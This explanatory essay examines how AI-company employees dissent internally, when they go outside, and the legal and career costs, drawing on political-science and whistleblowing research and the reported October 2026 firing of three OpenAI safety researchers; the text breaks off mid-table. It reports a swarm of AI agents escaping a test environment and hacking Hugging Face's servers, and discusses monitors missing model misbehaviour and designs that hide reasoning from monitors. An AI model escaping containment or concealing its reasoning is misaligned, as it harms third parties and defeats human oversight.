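# Internal Dissent at AI Companies: When Staff Go Outside, and Which Channels Lower the Cost

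## What counts as dissent and disclosure at an AI company?

Internal dissent at an AI company is an objection to a company decision that an employee makes to colleagues, managers or the board. At the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of these objections are about safety, such as whether a model is fit for release or whether the company should train a stronger one at all. Since 2024, some have become public through resignations, open letters, anonymous press reports and dismissals. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and the company and the researchers give different reasons for the dismissals. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could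 safely go to the public.

Suppose a safety researcher tests a model before its launch and finds that the monitoring software misses some of the model's misbehaviour. She asks for a delay. The executive in charge reads her memo, weighs it against other evidence and approves the launch. She has lost the dispute, meaning that the people with authority decided against her. She would also have lost if they had simply done nothing. She can stay and argue again over the next model, or resign, with or without a public explanation. She can also talk to a researcher at another organisation, send her memo to a reporter, or write to a legislator or a regulator. She could lose her job for some of these steps. The law may protect one or two of them, depending on details she may not know when she has to choose.

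### Who settles the dispute

A research lead can settle an everyday argument about a test or a training run, but decisions to release a model go to more senior people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for capabilities that could cause severe harm, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from the leadership, and the board can reverse a decision.

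When OpenAI made that committee independent, with the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair, it said company leaders would brief the members on safety evaluations for major releases. So unless someone who objects to a test writes to the committee directly, it may well hear about the dispute from the people who overruled them.

Any employee may use OpenAI's procedure for raising concerns to report a violation of the framework or a problem in how the company carries it out. Employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's advice, within limits for highly sensitive material. Neither right gives them a vote, and the chief executive has the authority to accept a risk that a researcher objects to, so she can be overruled even when everyone follows the rules.

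These arrangements are changing. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The following month, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was redrafting the framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), a November post, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before release to customers. The process it describes still includes the advisory group and the board committee. A researcher therefore has more points at which to object, but can also be overruled at each one.

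Outsiders rarely learn that any of this happened. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, its capability evaluations and its reasons for going ahead with major deployments, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. This does not include who objected or why. Research papers are a weak substitute. Fortune (2024) reported in October that Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for artificial general intelligence, had complained when he left about increasing limits on what he could say in published research. Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, had told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish on the risks, and said communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what could be published. Both men had left in disagreement, and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's request for comment on Kokotajlo's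 remarks.

Outsiders therefore see only a selection of the dissent inside these companies. Mills's account of the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, including whether to keep new models for internal use only, relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Readers cannot tell from it how many of the sources' colleagues hold the opposite view. OpenAI told her that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic told her that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

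### Telling the kinds of speech apart

Two facts do most of the sorting: whether the employee passes on information that is not public, and whether the company agreed to it.

Public dissent is open criticism of the company that reveals nothing confidential. Before his dismissal, Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers, posted "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, collects this and similar posts that staff wrote while employed there. Some people wait until they leave. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI safety team until May 2024, wrote in a parting message quoted by The Next Web that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

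An open letter usually belongs in the same category, but this depends on its contents. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which criticized confidentiality agreements in general terms. The letter that the three dismissed researchers published in October 2026 is a mixed case. They addressed it to OpenAI's safety committees and asked the company to keep working with outside auditors, which is plainly criticism and advice. But they also described how they had handled an executive's email and whom they had consulted about a project. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement.

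External disclosure means passing non-public information to anyone outside the company, with or without permission. Much of it is routine. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, work in its offices for six days to study how OpenAI's agents had behaved, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. METR acted as an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that a company allows to examine its models or safety practices. An employee who explains an unreleased model to such an evaluator is disclosing confidential information at the employer's request.

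A leak is an external disclosure that the company did not authorise, usually made anonymously to a journalist. In September 2026 a press article described the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model whose reasoning was said to be harder for people to follow, and OpenAI looked for the source. The three researchers deny that any of them was the source.

The dispute over the October dismissals is largely about permission, which can be hard to establish. OpenAI's research leaders wrote, in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They added that the investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the researchers' letter described, and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In *OpenAI cannot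 make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answer that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, and that OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, the company's technical contact for METR in that investigation, says OpenAI told him orally, without details, that he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

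The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's security team found that some of the three had exchanged messages, reportedly disappearing ones, with an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. OpenAI did not give its evidence in the statement, and the researchers' account rests on their own word, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether these were authorised conversations or leaks. The company had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three external researchers.

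A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay. Protection depends on what is reported, who reports it and to whom. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under it, an employee whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks can be protected when reporting such a danger to the state's attorney general. The same report might not be protected if it came from a colleague in sales, or if the employee emailed it to a newspaper instead. Protection does not require the company's consent, so a disclosure can breach company policy and still be protected.

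The table sorts the main routes by who receives the objection or information, whether the sender's name is known, and whether the company allowed the contact.

| Route | Recipient | Is the person named? | Did the company permit the contact? | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection in a meeting or memo | Colleagues, managers, safety committee, board | Yes | Yes | Internal dissent |
| Report through a company procedure for concerns | Compliance or legal staff, sometimes the board | Depends on the procedure | Yes | Internal dissent; sometimes a protected disclosure |
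| Critical post or open letter with no confidential content | The public | Usually | Often without asking; contracts may restrict it | Public dissent |
| Authorised talk with an auditor | Outside evaluator | Yes | Yes, within agreed limits | External disclosure |
| Private talk about confidential work | Independent researcher | To the recipient, rarely to the company | No | Leak |
| Document sent to a reporter | Journalist, then the public | Rarely in print | No | Leak |
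| Report to an attorney general or regulator | Public authority | Either way | Permission is beside the point if the law protects the report | External disclosure; often a protected disclosure |
| Confidential briefing of a legislator | Legislator or staff | Either way | Usually not | External disclosure; protection varies |

### The terms of employment

Most people in these cases work in the United States under at-will employment. Either side can end the job at any time without giving a reason, though an employer can't dismiss someone for a reason the law forbids. This makes an employer's motive hard to prove. In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from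 three different employees this week*. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections and that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders and campaigns for stronger protection, so the article argues for one side. But the timing fits both accounts of her dismissal, so the motive would be hard to prove whichever is true.

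A confidentiality agreement, often called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, restricts leaks by forbidding an employee to share the company's non-public information, usually even after leaving. A non-disparagement clause restricts public dissent by forbidding criticism of the company, which can include true statements that reveal no secrets. A former employee bound by both could not show a reporter an internal memo about a disputed launch or tell a conference audience that the launch was a mistake.

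The last term is vested equity. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or rights to shares, which employees earn in instalments by staying. The part already earned has vested, and the rest normally lapses when the employee leaves. Vested equity should be safe in a dispute with the employer, but in a private company it may be worth little in practice until the company allows a sale, and an exit agreement can put conditions on keeping it. In 2024, Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, before OpenAI backed down. Someone who is still employed could also lose future instalments. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* gives the possible loss of these payouts, together with at-will employment, as a reason why OpenAI staff may not trust the company's whistleblowing policy to protect them.

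### Dangerous but legal

Whistleblower law in the United States developed around wrongdoing that a statute already names, such as fraud or the dumping of waste, so an employee who reports a violation can point to the rule. Disputes over AI models often involve no such rule. In the opening example, the researcher and her executive disagree about a probability. She thinks the monitoring is too weak for the launch, and he thinks it is good enough. If he had the authority to accept the risk and followed the company's procedure, she may have nothing to report that an ordinary statute would cover, even if she turns out to be right.

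*A Right to Warn* argued in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower protections cover people who report violations of law, whereas the risks that worried its signatories were not yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Hugging Face incident. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the escape and warned a government body, they argue, it is unclear whether any existing law would have protected that person, because private-sector protections mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing and most state laws cover only reports of illegality. The gap is widest in the debates that Mills describes, where some employees want their companies to stop training new models altogether, because training a model that some of a company's own researchers consider uncontrollable is not obviously illegal in itself.

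Numerical thresholds also leave gaps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, sets a much lower threshold that includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A model that might plausibly help to kill twenty people falls below both thresholds, so an employee who objects to releasing it would need other grounds.

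Two of the experts Transformer interviewed, Koch and the policy analyst Iskander Haykel, noted that general whistleblower laws might already cover some AI workers. Protections for people who report financial irregularities, for instance, could help an employee whose concern can be framed as one. That works better for a misleading statement to investors than for a forecast about what a model will do next year. Haykel also doubted that a law written for public health would clearly cover a danger such as AI persuasion.

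Lawmakers could close the gap by protecting warnings about danger itself, but informed colleagues can disagree about what is dangerous, and Transformer reports that executives fear staff would give away trade secrets in the name of whistleblowing. Federal law already has a middle standard, "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, which requires more than unease but less than a crime. However, the statute that uses it covers government employees, and the people who build frontier models work for private companies.

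## Why would someone who loses an internal dispute go outside?

The researcher who failed to delay the launch still has her job and may have little legal protection if she talks about the dispute, so it is easier for her to keep quiet. Two lines of research try to explain why some people in her position speak anyway. In the losing-faction account, which comes from the study of politics, people who lose inside an organisation seek outside allies to reopen the decision. In the whistleblowing account, which comes mostly from management research, people disclose when they see wrongdoing, internal reporting fails and they can bear the consequences they expect.

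### Changing who takes part

The losing-faction account starts with the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who argued in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) that the outcome of a conflict depends on its scope, meaning who takes part in it. If Harry joins a quarrel between Tom and Dick, the balance changes whatever Harry does. Someone who can keep a conflict small enough can know in advance who will win. Schattschneider wrote that losers in a private conflict appeal to public authority for relief when they find their situation intolerable. He called keeping a conflict private "privatization" and drawing more people into it "socialization". The struggle between the two also runs through his 1960 book *The Semi-Sovereign People*.

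Someone who loses an internal dispute can gain by going outside because bringing in more people can change the result. Suppose five people at a company are discussing a launch, and two want a delay but three don't. If the same five meet again next week with the same evidence, the launch will win again, so a better memo probably won't help. If two outsiders joined the meeting and backed the delay, it would win by four to three, even if none of the original five changed their mind. The two losers therefore look for outsiders who are likely to agree with them. Outsiders can't object to a launch they haven't heard about, so the losers have to disclose it to them.

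Outsiders rarely get a vote in a company's decisions, but they may control something the chief executive needs. A legislator can call a hearing, a large customer can withhold a contract, and an evaluator can refuse to vouch for the tests. Once launching on schedule risks one of these responses, the chief executive may prefer a month's delay.

Widening the conflict can also go badly for the losers. The winners can recruit allies too, and the newcomers may take up a different dispute. Schattschneider thought a bigger, unrelated conflict that drew away the public's attention was more dangerous to a conflict than a frontal attack. A company that accuses the researcher of giving away secrets may shift the debate from the launch to her conduct.

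The losers may also be wrong. *Misperceptions as Political Conflict* applies Schattschneider's ideas to people who publicly resisted the evidence that vaccination does not cause autism. These people invited audiences to join their side and changed the terms of the debate, so the authorities lost control of it. A mistaken faction can use the same method as a correct one, so a faction's success in attracting allies is poor evidence that it was right.

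### Bargaining inside the organisation

Schattschneider was writing about national politics, while the political scientist Graham Allison looked inside a government, first in a 1969 article on the Cuban missile crisis and then in his 1971 book *Essence of Decision*. One of his three models, which he called bureaucratic politics in the article and governmental politics in the book, treats a decision as the result of bargaining among officials who each have some power. Sometimes one group wins outright, but more often the result is a mixture that nobody intended. Officials' jobs affect which sides of a problem they see and predict much of what they will argue for. By the same logic, a head of safety will tend to see the danger in a launch, and a head of sales will tend to see what the company loses by waiting.

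For a losing group, the most important part of Allison's model is the action channel, the regular procedure for making a certain kind of decision. The procedure determines who takes part, when they come in and what advantages they have. A researcher who is allowed to send a memo but not to attend the meeting is at a disadvantage before anyone reads her argument. Going outside moves the dispute to a place where other people have the advantage. Allison's model covers this move, since he counted members of Congress, the press and interest groups among the possible players.

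The model has serious critics. *Rethinking Allison's Models* concluded that all three of Allison's models needed substantial reformulation. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein found that the 1999 revised edition neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the conceptual problems of the original. A model with so many players and private stakes can also fit almost any outcome after the event. The losing-faction account depends only on the model's modest claim that rules about who takes part affect what an organisation decides.

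In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, first published in 1974, Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon in the 1960s, described how officials fight internal disputes. He gave examples of policies that look like one coordinated plan but may be shaky compromises between rivals. If that is true, the loser of a dispute has some reason to think the decision can be reopened. The 2006 edition has separate chapters on manoeuvres to affect information, on the uses of the press and on Congress. Officials can use all three to influence a decision without winning the internal argument.

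People who expect to win an internal dispute can manoeuvre too, by limiting who is consulted. *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments* (Gelb and Halperin, 1972) describes how two CIA leaders, Allen Dulles and Richard Bissell, won President Kennedy's approval for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. They stressed how sensitive the operation was and persuaded him to exclude most of the experts at the State Department and the CIA. They took their papers away after each meeting so that nobody could analyse them. They also assured Kennedy that the invaders could escape to nearby mountains and fight on as guerrillas. But less than a third of the force had any guerrilla training, and an almost impassable swamp lay between the beach and the mountains. A larger group might well have caught these problems. There can be good reasons for secrecy about an AI model, as there were for a covert operation, but it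 can still exclude the people most likely to object.

Leaking lets people who lose a dispute within a small group take their case to a wider audience. An official who shares the administration's view can hold a press conference, but one whose view has lost usually needs a quieter route. *Bureaucratic Objectives and Tactical Uses of the Press* (1973) notes that some news comes from officials who give reporters information on their own initiative and without authority. Adweek's *Why Do Leakers Leak?* describes the policy leak, in which someone uses a document or inside information to draw attention to an argument for or against a proposal. But it also lists the goodwill leak, which an official makes to earn a future favour from a reporter, often on a subject in which the official has little involvement, so a leak is weak evidence that its source has lost a dispute.

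Most people who lose an internal dispute do not go outside. After the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, became public in 1971, Halperin and his former colleague Leslie Gelb explained in Time's *The Rules of the Game* why so few officials had protested openly. Halperin said he knew of no full-time government employee who had worked on Vietnam, resigned and publicly cited disagreement with the policy. Officials could tell themselves that they would do more good by staying, and he thought this was often true. They also expected that nobody would care, he said, partly because nobody had ever made a difference by resigning publicly. Resigning publicly also felt like betraying the boss and seemed ungentlemanly. Gelb added that junior officials saw themselves as understudies for the next role up, and that people who stayed within the consensus got part of what they wanted. Those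 who favoured negotiation, for example, got a pause in the bombing.

These are two insiders' recollections of one war, but they expose a gap in the losing-faction account. People in organisations regularly lose internal disputes, yet very few of them take the matter outside. A loser may have something to gain by widening the conflict, but the account doesn't explain why most losers choose not to.

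### Seeing wrongdoing and deciding to report it

Research on whistleblowing begins with the individual's choice. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that an unhappy member of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain in order to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work. A person can also do both by resigning and explaining why. If she is senior enough, leaving may itself signal dissent. Gelb thought that the departure of George Ball, a senior State Department official who opposed the escalation in Vietnam, would have had an enormous effect even without leaked documents.

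*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) treats whistleblowing as a form of voice and breaks it into four decisions. An employee first judges whether something she has seen is illegal, immoral or illegitimate. If so, she decides whether to report it to someone who might be able to act. The organisation then decides whether to stop the activity, and finally whether to punish her. The process can then repeat. If a complaint to an ombudsman fails, she may go to the press, and if she suffers retaliation, she may report that as a second wrong.

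An employee's decision to report depends on several judgements. She has to think the matter serious and know where to take it. She also has to believe that reporting will work and that no other action would achieve the same result. Then she considers what she might lose, and whether she has other job prospects and people who would support her. Near and Miceli suspect that she considers the chance of success before the risk of punishment, because if she expects a report to achieve nothing, she has no need to work out what she might lose by making it. They cite a survey of American federal employees in which about 80% named effectiveness as one of their two most important motives, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. Stated motives are imperfect evidence, since people may prefer to call themselves practical rather than afraid.

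On this account, employees who go outside have usually complained internally first. Near and Miceli expect an employee to go outside when internal complaints have failed, or when she fears their consequences, doubts they will work or doesn't know the procedure. They cite case studies in which most corporate whistleblowers considered themselves very loyal. These employees had complained internally because they believed they were helping the company, and went outside only after it had rebuffed and punished them. In Hirschman's terms, loyalty had kept them using voice inside the company until the company's response ended that loyalty.

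Near and Miceli also explain why speaking up is less risky for some employees. They treat power as the opposite of dependence. An employee who could easily find another job depends less on her employer and has less to lose. An employer that could not easily replace her is less free to punish her, since she might leave and take her knowledge. By this reasoning, large organisations should retaliate more often, because they can more easily give one person's work to someone else.

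Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing has an awkward boundary. They exclude attempts to change an action that the organisation has legitimate authority to take, meaning that members and society accept its right to do so, and class these as some other form of dissent. Yet they also say that illegitimacy depends on who is judging. The launch our researcher opposed was authorised and legal. She has only lost an argument if she thinks it was a poor decision, but she is a potential whistleblower if she thinks it immoral to expose the public to the risk, even though the facts are the same. The boundary is even less clear for people whose job is to look for problems. Near and Miceli count auditors and others in oversight roles as whistleblowers even when reporting wrongdoing is one of their official duties, and a safety tester's role is similar.

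### A simple model of the choice

A short formula combines what the two accounts have in common. Let x be the chance that disclosure changes the decision, and s the chance that staying inside changes it. V is the value she places on the change, and C is the extra personal cost of going outside. Staying is worth sV to her, and going outside is worth xV − C. She discloses when going outside is worth more:

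(x − s)V > C

V and C have to be in the same units. Here they are years of salary, so V = 5 means she would give up five years' pay to be certain of the change. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Situation | x | s | V | C | (x − s)V | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Stays inside |
| Legal protection lowers the cost | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Discloses |
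| A better internal channel is added to the protection | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Stays inside |

At the starting point, disclosure triples her chance of success, but that increase is worth only one year's pay to her and would cost her one and a half years' pay. Legal protection leaves her chances unchanged but lowers the cost below the gain. The better internal channel then halves what she could gain by going outside. A smaller improvement would also keep her inside, because with C at 0.8, any s above 0.14 is enough.

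A company could also keep her inside by raising C with threats, or by lowering x so that outsiders couldn't act on what she told them. All three methods look the same from outside, because nobody there hears from her. But only raising s gives her a better chance of changing the launch decision. At s = 0.2 that chance is twice what it was, although she will still lose four times out of five. A fall in leaks therefore does not show that a company's internal channel has improved.

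Halperin's reasons for official silence fit the formula fairly well. The belief that one can do more by staying raises s, and the belief that nobody will care lowers x. Betraying the boss and breaking a gentleman's code count toward C, although neither involves money. The formula also reflects Near and Miceli's idea that effectiveness comes first. If x is no higher than s, she will not disclose for any positive C, so legal protection alone cannot persuade her. Because V differs between people, those who disclose will tend to be those who care most. With C at its original value, a colleague with the same chances would disclose only if V were above 7.5.

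Anonymity also lowers C. If exposure would cost her six years' pay and she puts the chance of exposure at one in four, the expected cost is 1.5 years' pay, the figure in the first row. If she thinks exposure is less likely, the expected cost is lower, even though exposure would hurt just as much.

The formula simplifies the choice by treating it as a single moment, whereas Near and Miceli describe a process in which the employee learns from each rebuff. She may at first expect her managers to listen, so that s is higher than x, and then lower her estimate of s each time they refuse. She may also be wrong about all four quantities, especially x, since few people have ever taken a dispute to a legislator.

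### Where the accounts predict different things

Both accounts predict that people will complain inside first and go outside after they fail, so this pattern, however common, cannot show which account is better. They differ on the following points.

| | Losing-faction account | Whistleblowing account |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after the defeat, while others can still reverse the decision, or when new allies appear | After the evidence of wrongdoing is clear and internal reports have failed, even if the decision is final |
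| Choice of recipient | Someone sympathetic with influence over the company | Someone with the authority or duty to correct the wrong |
| Alone or in a group | Usually with others who lost the same dispute | Often alone, since it depends on what one person saw |
| Need for evidence of wrongdoing | None; the belief that the decision is a mistake is enough | Essential, at least in the discloser's own judgement |
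| Response to legal protection | Weak, unless the law covers policy disagreements and the protected recipient has real power | Stronger, if the person also expects the report to work |

Timing is the easiest of these to observe. A group that wants to stop a launch gains most by acting before it, so a disclosure a year later fits the losing-faction account poorly unless a similar decision is coming up. A whistleblower may still want to speak that late, to have a wrong recorded or to prevent a repetition. But timing can mislead, because someone may wait for her shares to vest or for a new job to begin, and her delay would then reflect C rather than her motive for speaking.

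The choice of recipient is better evidence of whether someone is acting as a faction member or a whistleblower when influence and formal authority belong to different recipients. Suppose a regulator has a duty to receive safety reports but no power to delay a launch, while a newspaper has no official role but worries the company's investors. A faction would go to the newspaper, while a whistleblower, on the simplest reading, would go to the regulator. Near and Miceli would add that a whistleblower who doubts the regulator's ability to act will look elsewhere, so the two predictions differ less.

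Acting in a group has advantages under either account. Several witnesses are more credible than one, and an employer will find it harder to replace ten researchers than one. The losing-faction account gives another reason to expect group action, because the faction exists before anyone discloses anything. Its members have argued on the same side, know who agrees with them and can agree on what to ask for. A lone report from someone who took no part in the dispute would be hard to explain on this account.

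In principle, evidence of wrongdoing is the clearest way to tell the explanations apart. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, found that observers were more likely to report wrongdoing when it was serious and their evidence was convincing. But their survey was about people who had already seen something they thought was wrong, so it could not show how many employees go outside over a decision they consider merely dangerous or unwise.

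Legal protection is harder to use as a test than it looks. In the formula, a lower C makes anyone more likely to disclose, whatever her motive. But a law that protects only reports of wrongdoing lowers C only for people who can show wrongdoing, so it doesn't help a group that has merely lost a policy argument. The useful comparison is therefore between people the law covers and people it doesn't. There is also reason to doubt the whistleblowing prediction itself. *Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process* (Near, Dworkin and Miceli, 1993) concluded from earlier research that legal sanctions had done very little to encourage whistleblowing.

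### Conscience, companies and mixed motives

The losing-faction account can apply to people who act from conscience. Many dissenters would still dislike it because it seems to turn an act of conscience into a tactic, but that objection is partly a misunderstanding. Schattschneider described what happens when more people join a conflict, and his argument holds whatever their reasons for joining. Allison thought that officials fought hard because the stakes were high and each believed his own view was right. Conscientious people also need tactics, and *Strategy for public interest leaking* recommends anonymous disclosure to them because an open complaint invites reprisals, gives managers time to hide the evidence and delays public awareness of the problem.

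The objection is right about people who would speak even if they expected no effect. The formula can't account for them, because its left side is zero when x equals s. One way to fix this is to add a term D for the value of having done one's duty, so that the condition becomes (x − s)V + D > C. In the first row of the table, a D of 0.6 is enough for the researcher to disclose. But an analyst who can choose D freely can explain any disclosure after the event, so the term is useful only with some independent sign of duty, such as a person speaking when the decision can no longer be changed and she has nothing to gain.

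Outsiders cannot judge how far to trust an account by the speaker's sincerity alone. Gelb and Halperin's rules for officials include saying what will convince rather than what one believes. Allison observed that people who admit doubt lose to people who sound sure, so someone who is 51% confident has a reason to argue as if she were certain. A researcher can honestly believe that a launch is dangerous and still have learned, over months of internal argument, to leave out the evidence against her view, and the executive who approved the launch has learned to argue the same way.

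Another objection is that a theory of government agencies may not fit companies. In Washington, Congress and other departments have their own claims on a decision, so an official who loses in one place can take the dispute elsewhere. In a company, the chief executive usually has a clear right to decide, and outsiders have no such right. Defense.info's *Crisis Management and Decision-Making* reports that Allison and his later co-author Philip Zelikow thought their analysis also applied to organisations below the national level, such as military ones. This only slightly weakens the objection, because an army is still part of a government.

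Schattschneider offers a better reply. He described losers of private conflicts who appealed to public authority, so a company dispute is closer to his case than a quarrel between two departments. He also observed that one of the most effective ways to check a conflict is to avoid creating a public agency with the power to do anything about it. For an employee, this affects x. If a regulator can order a delay, telling the regulator may change the decision. Otherwise, disclosure has to work indirectly, through customers, investors, colleagues or the prospect of a new law, and its chance of success is probably lower and certainly harder to estimate. The reasoning about agencies therefore mostly applies to companies too, but with different numbers.

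The strongest objection to any neat comparison is that one person can have both motives. Gelb and Halperin describe officials who pursue organisational and personal interests as well as what they believe is right. The head of a safety team may believe that a model is dangerous and also know that a delay would bring her team more staff. She may think that her managers did wrong by breaking a promise, and also have the policy aim of reversing the launch. If asked which of these made her speak, she may answer honestly and still be mistaken.

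Sorting people into strategists and whistleblowers is therefore unlikely to work. Comparing situations is more likely to, because some employees lose an argument without seeing anything they would call wrongdoing, and others see wrongdoing without having been in a dispute. If the first group often goes outside, losing itself helps explain why people do so. If only the second group does, the whistleblowing account is enough, and a lost dispute is just how some people learn that internal reporting has failed.

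## When do staff turn to outside safety researchers?

When an employee worries about an AI model, the outsider closest to their work is usually a safety researcher at another organisation. METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research study the same problems as the companies' safety teams, and their researchers write papers together. These outside researchers can follow a technical objection that a reporter might need a week to understand. They can't order a company to delay a launch, but they can influence it by publishing their findings and by agreeing or refusing to vouch for its tests.

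Contacts between AI company staff and outside safety researchers rarely become public. Some did in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times and based on information from the three researchers, OpenAI and unnamed people familiar with the events.

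### The argument over hidden reasoning

A reasoning model, the kind OpenAI introduced in late 2024, works through a problem in writing before it answers. People or monitoring software can read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that the model is about to cheat or break a rule. The written steps were meant to make models better at mathematics and coding, and Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, called their value for safety a "happy coincidence".

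In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this way of observing their models. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors. The three were therefore defending a position that senior people across the industry had already endorsed.

A company could still build a model that does more of its reasoning in internal numbers, sometimes called "neuralese", and writes down fewer steps. Such a model might reason for longer and perform better, but a monitor would have less of its reasoning to read. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed efforts to build models like this. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the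 company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing a model's reasoning. Balesni says he circulated it among colleagues and raised it with a senior executive and a board member. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

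Unlike an objection to a single launch, this proposal needed outsiders. If OpenAI alone gave up a more powerful design, a rival could adopt it and pull ahead, so each company has a reason to hold back only if the others do too. Staff could not arrange that by winning an argument inside OpenAI. The researchers' letter described Balesni's task as "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

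### Korbak's work with METR

OpenAI researchers were reading chains of thought to find out how hundreds of the company's agents had worked together to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's leaders agreed that METR should investigate too, but staff disagreed about how much it should see. OpenAI told the Journal that Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access.

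OpenAI approved a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR. METR then hired Greenblatt, who had publicly called for an investigation, as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak says he talked with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time.

Greenblatt now had two reasons to talk to OpenAI staff. Balesni was allowed to discuss the monitoring proposal with him, and Korbak was allowed to discuss the logs. Either conversation might have strayed into the design of an unreleased model, which neither permission obviously covered, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

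### The leak inquiry

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". He added that he worried about starting a race to build models that nobody could monitor.

Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt was the leaker and wanted to read any Signal messages the three had exchanged with him. The investigators saw that some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings.

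Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three say they have never shared any with anyone outside the company. OpenAI has publicly accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which is different from accusing them of being the article's source. It is also unclear what the information was about. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, the Journal wrote about the designs of models, whereas Bloomberg reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

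The three say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. They do report what their managers told them, and Wang reports a different reason from the other two.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment |
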